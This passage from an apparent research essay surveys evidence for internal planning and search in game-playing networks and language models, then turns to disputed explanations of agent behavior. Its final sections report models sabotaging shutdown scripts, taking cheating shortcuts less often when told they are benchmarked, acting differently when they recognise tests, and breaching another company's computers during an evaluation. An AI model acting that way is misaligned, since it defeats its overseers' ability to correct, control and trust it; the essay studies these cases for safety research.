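The mechanism turns out to include something like that rule. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of it from the weights of another DRC. This network keeps 96 grids of internal values, called channels, and 59 of them store planned paths. In one channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

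1. Weights that read the board place short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights lengthen each piece a little at a time, more strongly straight ahead than around a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that lengthen paths also carry these values back along a path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

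Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network depends on the stored paths by erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

They also interfered with individual steps. In one level, they made the negative values near a wall positive, and the network planned a path straight through the wall. Across a larger sample, the same edit stopped a path from fading in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but only 49% for channels that store moves in roughly the next ten steps. When they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes for a box both stayed active.

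The evidence for internal search is stronger for this network than for the others discussed here. The network holds several candidate paths, the strength of each path works as its score, and changing that strength has the predicted effect. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

Training subtracted 0.1 points for every move, so a planner that had adopted the training objective would score a long path below a short one. The network's path values, however, don't reflect length. The network normally chooses short paths because they are the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this by filling in part of two paths, 13 and 7 squares long. The network chose the longer path when each had two squares left to fill in, but the shorter path when the longer one had three squares left and the shorter one had two.

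Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, and it is debatable whether this network does. The path values track whether a route can reach a target without hitting anything, which is part of what makes a plan good. But they don't encode the preference for short routes, which comes only from how fast paths grow. A researcher who looked for a stored penalty on length would not find one, and might wrongly conclude that length doesn't affect which route the network chooses.

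The description "it wants to solve the level in few moves" is still useful in ordinary levels, because the shortest path is usually the first to connect. The mechanistic account is better for predicting failures. The network trained on levels of 10 by 10 squares, and its path values fade with distance. It solves zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but fails on larger ones, even though the only new requirement is longer paths. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the paths by 1.2, a repair the goal description would not have suggested, and the network then solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25.

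Their account also leaves some behavior unexplained. The player sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another and then returns to the first, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch. Moving the player by a single square can also change the plan for no apparent reason. But the main parts of the mechanism seem stable, since four more networks with different random seeds developed similar ones.

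### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible sequences of moves. Researchers can switch off the search and let the network's policy choose each move in a single pass. The network is still strong without search, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

A released Leela network learns by imitation, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains. Its policy learns to match how often an explicit search visited each move in the engine's games against itself. Training therefore favors anything that gives the same answers as the search, which could be a search inside the network or a large collection of shortcuts.

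In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White checkmates with a rook on the third move, counting both players' moves. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the network takes the rook's move into account when it chooses the knight's move.

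The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, then transferred its internal values for one square from the altered run to the original. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the third move lands, the odds of the correct first move fell by an average equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

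One component carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, switching off this connection, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could also identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

The network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, which is look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines of play, and they note that they followed only one and didn't test whether the network compares several. They also selected puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the results don't show how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary moves.

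*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how a network chooses between alternative lines of play. It uses 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. We would expect this if the network had both lines available and their later moves affected the choice.

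Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although those of the seventh were faint. The results for the opponent's replies are harder to reconcile with search, because a player who searches has to consider what the opponent will do. Probes could find some information about the replies, but when a reply landed on a square of its own, disturbing that square had no significant direct effect. The information may be spread out in a way that these tests miss, or the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation. Cruz says he can't tell whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

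In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network. For each position, they listed the 100 internal features that most affected each of the network's top two moves. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. The small overlap fits the idea that the network represents candidate moves separately, but it is weak evidence that the network compares their outcomes. Leela calculates a move's score from the squares where the piece starts and lands, so a network that only matched patterns might also use different features for different moves.

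Lin and colleagues also describe a position in which White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29% and gave 36% to a pawn capture. Removing a white pawn that seems unrelated to the checkmate raised the checkmate's probability to 92%. Describing the network as wanting to win predicts the checkmate in both positions. By editing features, they traced the low probability in the first position to the network giving too much weight to defense.

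### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that this kind of mistake is common in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice after an earlier layer but not after the last. They call these forgotten puzzles, and collected 8,648 of them using much the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues.

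Look-ahead seems to work normally in these positions. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solves, and cutting the same single connection still made the winning move less likely. However, the later layers increasingly favor safe play. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68%.

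To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values just before the last layer so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The late layers usually improve the network's play, however. Its rating is about 1,050 if the calculation stops after the tenth layer, compared with about 2,270 for the full network.

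Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training examples on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93% of its visits to the winning move. Training on these positions would have rewarded the network for playing that move, so the training objective didn't cause the failures. The positions probably never came up in training, and a preference for safety that works well in most games carried over to positions where it gives up the win.

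Besides choosing moves, Leela's network can estimate who will win from a given position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose. Getting these ratings requires running the network again on each new position, as the full engine does when it searches, and a single pass may lack this information. The same weights can therefore produce a good evaluation, but the policy doesn't reliably match it.

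The evidence for search in Leela's policy network is therefore mixed. Researchers have read out future moves, found signs of competing lines and changed the network's choice by interfering with either. They haven't found a step that scores the outcomes of those lines and picks the best. Even the parts they did find don't reliably predict its moves. In thousands of puzzles, the network found a winning sacrifice but didn't play it.

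### Strong chess without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. They took positions from 10 million games on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. Their largest network has 270 million weights. During play, a program gives the network each legal move in turn and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

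In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have solved most of them from memory.

Whether it plays without search depends on whether we mean the whole program or only the network. The program generates every legal move, gets a score for each from the network and picks the best, which is a search one move deep. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) calls playing from predicted values in this way depth-one search, and says that it chooses better moves than networks that output a move directly. The network only supplies the scores, which it could produce by searching internally or by using judgments formed during training. We can't tell which from its results. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it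 may look ahead internally, because it is similar in design and strength to the Leela network they studied.

A strong chess network can also do more processing on difficult patterns without looking ahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines Maia, a network that plays without search and has a setting for skill. At higher settings, the components that matter most for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, are in later layers. But a network can recognize a fork from the current position, so this shift to later layers isn't evidence that Maia reasons about later moves.

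Adding explicit search still makes a large difference. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, their largest network was rated 2299 and Leela's policy network 2292. When Leela could also simulate 400 continuations before each move, its rating rose to 2858. That 566-point gain corresponds to an expected score of about 96% against the version without search. Engines with more time are stronger still. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, although these come from a different rating list.

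"It wants to win" describes all these players well, but it doesn't let us predict that extra time would help only the ones with explicit search.

### The coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the mouse that went to the empty corner, also trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

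The result rules out "It wants the coin", but at least two other descriptions remain. The agent might want to reach the end of the level, or it might have heuristics such as "run right" and "jump when something is in the way". The table compares what each description predicts.

| Test | "It wants the coin" | "It wants the end of the level" | "Run right and jump over obstacles" |
|---|---|---|---|
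| Coin halfway along the level | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin and end of the level to the left of the start | Goes left | Goes left | Goes right |
| Dead end on the right, with a detour that starts to the left | Takes the detour | Takes the detour | Gets stuck |

The last two descriptions make the same prediction for the test in the top row, which moves the coin. The agent looked purposeful because it handled the obstacles well on its way to the wrong place. But training had rewarded those skills in level after level, and heuristics can produce them without any representation of the end of the level.

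The distinction would matter to someone trying to control the agent, because moving the end of the level would redirect an agent that pursues the end but not one that just runs right.

For the maze network studied by Mini and colleagues, "It wants the cheese" predicted the mouse's choices at forks much better than "It wants the corner". The statistical model with three distances made 38% fewer errors than the cheese description.

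An agent that pursued both goals, and gave up the cheese when it was too far away, would also make choices that depend on distance, so this dependence alone doesn't show that the network uses heuristics. The kind of distance is more informative. The model of Mini and colleagues includes both the walking distance and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance helps predict the choice even after accounting for walking distance. Straight-line distance doesn't affect how many moves it takes to reach the cheese, so an agent that compared routes would have no reason to use it, whereas a heuristic that responds to cheese nearby in the image would depend on it.

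The experiments inside the maze network don't reveal a search either. Taufeeque and colleagues found competing routes and something like scores for them in a Sokoban network, but Mini and colleagues found neither in the maze network. Mini and colleagues' statistical model predicts many of the mouse's choices but doesn't explain how the network makes them.

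## Evidence from inside language models

To look for plans in a language model, researchers choose tasks where a good answer requires preparation, such as ending a line of verse on a rhyme. They then check whether the network already represents the ending when the line begins. They can't look for plans square by square, as they can in a network that plays a board game.

### Three places where a model could search

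Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each position in the text. Every layer updates these lists. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and other components then process each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Researchers call each run a forward pass.

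One pass through a language model can combine several steps. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that the model used features for Texas in producing this answer. A feature is a pattern of internal values that corresponds to a recognizable concept, and they identified features by training a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state and used that result to find the capital, but this doesn't require comparing alternatives.

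A search inside a single forward pass could compare several short plans in parallel, but the number of layers limits how far it can extend each one.

A search could also extend over several words, because attention heads can read what the network computed at earlier positions as well as the words it wrote there. This gives the model a large memory, but each layer can still use only the results of earlier layers. A calculation that stays inside the network therefore can't have more sequential steps than there are layers, however long the text is. To take more steps, the model has to put an intermediate result into words and read it back. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits of that result.

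Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can take as many steps as they need. A model that writes down three plans, judges each one and follows the best is searching, even if no single forward pass performs a search. This kind of search should be the easiest to observe, as long as the written comparison determines the choice.

A model's written reasoning sometimes doesn't show how it reached its answer. When researchers bias a model toward a wrong answer, it often writes an explanation that leads to that answer. *What's the plan?* (2026) treats this as evidence of planning, because the model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasons. A written comparison of three plans could likewise justify a choice the network had already made.

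### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can write a rhyming line. It can improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyming word only at the end, or it can plan, choosing the rhyming word first and then writing a line that leads to it. Both methods could produce the same line, so the text alone doesn't show which one the model used.

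Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

They then changed these features to see how the model's writing would change. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model originally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature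 may stand for the animal as well as the word.

The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. In the carrot poem, the "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers tried changing the planned word at different positions in this poem, only the change at the line break affected the ending.

This is good evidence that the model represented a future word and wrote toward it. But it comes from one model, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some planned words in the other poems, or the model may have written those poems without planning.

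Whether the model compares alternatives is harder to establish. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active, and suppressing one let the other take over, much as competing paths do in the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied. But a search would choose between the two words by scoring the lines they lead to, which these experiments don't test. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and rabbits go with carrots, so simple associations could explain why both were active and why "rabbit" won.

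Adding "green" doesn't test for scoring either. It replaces the model's plan without showing how the model chose the original one, and the model wrote a line leading to "green" even when the first line ended in "light". As with the mouse's routes, a better test would be to lower the leading word's score, if the model computes one, and see whether the model switches to another word.

### Weaker results in other models

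Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in the open-weight Qwen-3 models. They point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing that sequence takes no planning.

Their definition therefore has two conditions. The representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later, and also to write something beforehand that prepares for it. Suppose a model already represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas". It will probably write "is" next, but it would write "is" before the name of any capital, so the second condition isn't met.

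Choosing between "a" and "an" is a simple example of preparing for a later word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an" only because the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen examined the internals of five models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, while the two smallest always chose "a".

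When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned noun (such as "accountant") in cases where a model had succeeded, "an" became less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely, and multiplying random features didn't. To test whether the noun features raise the probability of "an" directly, they repeated the changes while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the noun features seem to work partly through other features that select the article.

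This satisfies their definition of latent planning, but a simple heuristic would too. The model could pick a noun, look up its article and write the article first, without comparing "an accountant" with any alternative.

When writing rhyming couplets, the Qwen models did little of the preparation that Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do. The 14-billion-weight model rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and added features for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features affected the ending.

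To find out whether the rest of the line had also adapted, Hanna and Ameisen removed its last word and had the model complete it again, keeping the features for the new sound in place. The model was no more likely to find the new rhyme than when it completed the original line under the same conditions. The features they traced suggest that the model writes most of the line with little planning, then detects that the line is about to end and retrieves the sound it needs from the first line. Some features in the larger models did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night", but these appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

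In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested where in the text a model keeps the information it needs for a rhyme. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the network's state at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, these probes did clearly better than probes at the next position. On ordinary text, however, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

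Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completed lines took the other rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect, even though the probes could detect the rhyme there. Replacing the state at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme, so these two models seem to refer back to that word throughout the second line.

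The information at the line break in Gemma may be only the sound that the next line has to match, rather than a plan for a particular word. Five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect there, and three of them attend almost exclusively to the last word of the first line, so they could be copying its sound. Ma and Rui counted any ending with the right sound as a success, so their test can't distinguish a copied sound from a word chosen in advance.

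*What's the plan?* also reports that adding a pattern to many models' internal values changed their rhymes and their answers to questions. Together, these experiments show that models often carry information about an ending before they write it. They are much weaker evidence that models weigh one ending against another. The models are also small or old by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen found that preparation improved with size, so we can infer little about today's strongest models from weak results in the Qwen models.

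### Gradient descent on examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that a transformer can do this by running gradient descent inside a forward pass. Gradient descent is the optimization algorithm normally used to train networks. It repeatedly changes some numbers slightly in the direction that reduces an error.

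Suppose a prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, followed by a new input x. To predict the new output, we can fit a rule of the form ŷ = wx by making the average squared error on the examples small:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

If w starts at zero, one step of size η gives the prediction

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

A simplified attention head computes a sum of the same form. It weights the value from each earlier position (here yᵢ) by how well that position matches the current one (here xᵢx). One layer can therefore carry out one step, and several layers can carry out several steps.

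For example, if the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input is 3, the right answer is 6. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction is 3 after one layer, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three.

Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that do this and then trained transformers on many small regression problems. Trained networks with a single layer of simplified attention closely matched the construction. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald et al., 2023) found similar algorithms in transformers trained to predict the next item in simple artificial sequences.

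These networks were trained almost entirely on regression problems or artificial sequences, so it was unclear whether the result applied to models trained on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argued in 2023 that it probably didn't. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result whatever their order, but rearranging the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer. In their experiments with LLaMA-7B, learning from examples in the prompt also changed the model's outputs differently from training on the same examples.

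Even for regression, transformers may use an algorithm other than gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that successive layers of their transformers improved much faster than successive steps of gradient descent would. The layers more closely matched a version of Newton's method, which also uses the rate at which the slope of the error changes. The transformers also did well on badly scaled inputs, where gradient descent is slow. The two accounts make different predictions, although both describe the network as minimizing the same error.

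More recent work suggests that language models learn from examples in a prompt by recognizing the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different kinds of attention heads in twelve models. The ability to learn from examples depended mostly on heads that encode which task the examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. A model that recognizes a familiar task can use abilities it already has, without fitting anything to the examples.

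*Learning Without Training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a prompt's effect on part of a transformer is equivalent to a small, temporary change in its weights. This helps explain how a network with fixed weights can behave as if it had learned. But the equivalence holds for both useful and useless prompts, so it doesn't show that the network is minimizing error on the examples in the prompt.

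If some language models do run gradient descent on their prompts, they would be minimizing an error L over possible values of w, using the examples in the prompt. L depends only on w and those examples, so minimizing it does not favor outputs for their effect on anyone. By contrast, a system that chose outputs to make its predictions come true might write something that made the reader's next message easier to predict, and it could benefit from more influence over the reader.

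Such a network could still count as a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it runs an algorithm that improves a score. Describing it as minimizing the error on the examples would also be useful, since this lets us predict how its answer will change if we change an example. But that kind of objective doesn't give a system reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown.

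This could change if another part of the network used the fitted rule to choose actions. For example, if the prompt listed past actions and their scores, a network could fit a rule relating the two and then take the action with the highest predicted score. This would be a more elaborate version of Gwern's lever-pulling network. The objective relevant to risk would then be the score used to choose the action, so finding the error minimized in fitting the rule wouldn't be enough to predict what the system would pursue.

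### Arithmetic with many small rules

Arithmetic has well-known general algorithms, so it is a good test of whether a network that gets the right answers has learned one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded that several language models instead used a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a number falling in a certain range, and made suitable answers more likely. Many of these small effects could combine to produce the right answer without any single neuron determining it. Disabling the neurons whose patterns applied to a problem reduced accuracy on that problem more than disabling other important neurons.

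Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of work when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked like a small lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which doesn't match the process they found inside the model.

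Both "It is trying to give the correct sum" and the mechanistic account predict 95. But the mechanistic account also suggests what a mistake would look like. If the estimate were ten too low and the lookup still worked, we would expect 85.

Small rules can also be useful in very different kinds of text. The feature for adding 6 and 9, a single entry in an internal table, was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model correctly predicted 1995 as the year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

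*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more unified mechanism. It reports that three language models represent numbers as positions on a kind of spiral, with components that repeat at regular intervals, and add numbers by combining those positions. A component that repeats every ten numbers tracks the last digit, so the spiral may partly be another description of the same small rules. Under either description, the network calculates an answer without generating several sums and choosing the best.

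In a broader version of the heuristics view, an entire language model is a giant lookup table of shallow circuits, each of which recognizes some pattern and produces an output that other circuits can use. On this view, general-purpose search is unlikely inside the network, because it needs many steps in sequence and a detailed record of the plan so far. The model would have to pass that record forward one token at a time, and each token carries only about ten bits.

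The comparison with a table helps only if we remember that entries can be combined. Listing the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 takes 10,000 entries, but a table that gives the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the two numbers needs only 100. A model that combines such a table with a rough estimate of the sum can answer problems it has never seen, which Table could not do when the cheese was in the center.

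The claim about memory is also too strong. If a network makes a decision in an early layer, later layers can read that decision at every following position without going through the words. The "rabbit" features at the line break seem to be an example. This memory holds far more than ten bits, although it doesn't remove the limit on steps in sequence. Having shallow parts also doesn't mean the whole network is shallow, since a computer made of very simple circuits can run a search.

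The lookup-table view does predict that a model relying on shallow circuits should do much worse on unfamiliar problems with many dependent steps when it can't write out its reasoning. If a new model solves many more of these problems without writing out its reasoning, either its circuits can do more in a single pass or it has learned shortcuts that make the problems easier than they look.

### How much of the structural test is possible today

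In the rhyming experiments, researchers found possible alternatives in a small part of one model's behavior, but they did not find scores for them or a step that chose between them. Such experiments are so hard to extend to long tasks that two leading research teams have changed direction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but in December 2025 its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called even near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach". One obstacle is that methods for dividing a network's activity into features leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes the component look less important than it is. In addition, current models do much of their work over many rounds of text and tool use, which is far more complicated than one forward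 pass.

These problems mainly affect negative results. If researchers can't find a score for each alternative, the score may be in the part of the model's activity that their features don't capture. If disabling a suspected planning component changes nothing, another component may have taken over. So a large model may still search even if nobody has found a search in it.

Partial knowledge of a network can improve predictions of its behavior. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior was 0%. But the model was good at recognizing tests, and when researchers subtracted an internal pattern associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned something about how the model might act if it didn't recognize a test, even though they didn't know whether it compares the outcomes of its actions.

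Google DeepMind also recommends tests with a known answer. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. This is a useful check on the colleagues' methods because the researchers can tell whether they found the right goal. But a goal trained into a model deliberately may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

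Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate results of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Such a tool could help researchers find the alternatives a model is evaluating.

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. Anthropic's recent change of priorities partly reflects this concern. Its interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety soon, such as monitoring internal states and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

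One reason is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Mythos 5.2 may solve more problems this way because it searches internally or because it has better heuristics, so the improvement alone doesn't show that it searches. But it does make the absence of a written plan weaker evidence that the model has no plan. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to repeat experiments like the one with "rabbit" and "habit" on the problems that Mythos 5.2 can now solve silently, changing both the alternatives and their scores.

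## Disputed explanations of what language-model agents do

An agent here is a language model that a program runs repeatedly so that it can use tools, such as a command line, and respond to the results. When an agent does something alarming, researchers can't yet determine why from its weights, so people explain its behavior from its actions, its instructions and any reasoning it wrote out. These records usually fit more than one explanation, and the explanations can lead to different predictions about what the agent will do next time.

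### Network, character and system

We have to settle what "it" refers to before asking whether "It wants to finish the task" is true. "It" could be the network itself, with its fixed weights; a character whose words the network produces, such as the helpful assistant; or the whole system, including the instructions, the tools and the program that runs the network.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, apply words like "wants" and "believes" to the character a model plays. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A language model can keep its answers consistent with one another without having picked anything. If we ask for the object at the end and then regenerate the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the answers.

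On this account, the first half of a conversation may fit both an assistant that wants to help and one that only wants to seem helpful, and the network could continue as either. We should therefore expect a changed prompt to change the apparent goal, even though the weights stay the same. The behavior can still be harmful, because a model playing a character that fears deletion can send the same commands as a system with a lasting aim to survive.

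Role play is less useful for predicting tendencies that training has strengthened across many prompts. For instance, the grader gap that Højmark and colleagues measured in versions of o3 tended to grow during reinforcement learning. A tendency like that might show up no matter which character the prompt suggests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small November 2026 test of two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs, and in 53% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. "It takes the shortcut when there is one" is a fair description of the older model with or without the line, but whether it fits the newer model depends on the prompt.

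Fable 5.2 may want to cheat and hide this when someone is watching, or the added line may have suggested a character who saw honest conduct as the point of the exercise. A line that mentioned a speed benchmark would help separate these explanations, because it would still reveal that someone was measuring the model but would not suggest that honesty was the point. peralice tested Fable 5.2 with only the line about behavior, since such tests are expensive, and calls the results very tentative.

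The character that talks to users may also be a poor guide to what the same network does when it works as an agent. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, compares it to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who probably sincerely wanted good relations but didn't control the army and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky formed this view mainly by using the models. One could test it by asking a model in conversation what it would do in some situation, then putting it in that situation with real tools and comparing its actions with its answer.

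The rest of the system can matter even more than the character. After its agents broke into another company's computers during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure in that kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the program and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) used for ChatGPT. A description of goals that fits the system in the laboratory may therefore be badly wrong about the system customers use, and vice versa.

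A goal's origin also affects how far we should expect the goal to carry over from one task to another. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that AI agents currently act for purposes imposed from outside, whereas living things have their own. This difference may not affect what an agent does within a single task, but it should affect behavior across tasks, because an imposed purpose ought to change when the people imposing it change their instructions.

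### Why some models disabled their own shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported an experiment in which some models seemed to act with the purpose of avoiding shutdown. Partway through a series of simple math problems, each model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut down its machine. Some models then sabotaged the shutdown script and continued working. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

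One explanation for a model resisting shutdown is that it wants to survive. Another is that its instructions conflicted, since it was told both to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, without a clear priority between them. Palisade Research tried to remove the conflict with stronger wording, going as far as telling the model that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance became less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script.

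Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and tested their own wording on Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for the next problem, so even looking at the shutdown script counted as a failure.

| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
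| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, including the math | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original wording, but shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

They also tried the situations in the last three rows on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each, and both models always complied. (A run of 1,000 successes is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and a run of 500 with about 0.6%.)

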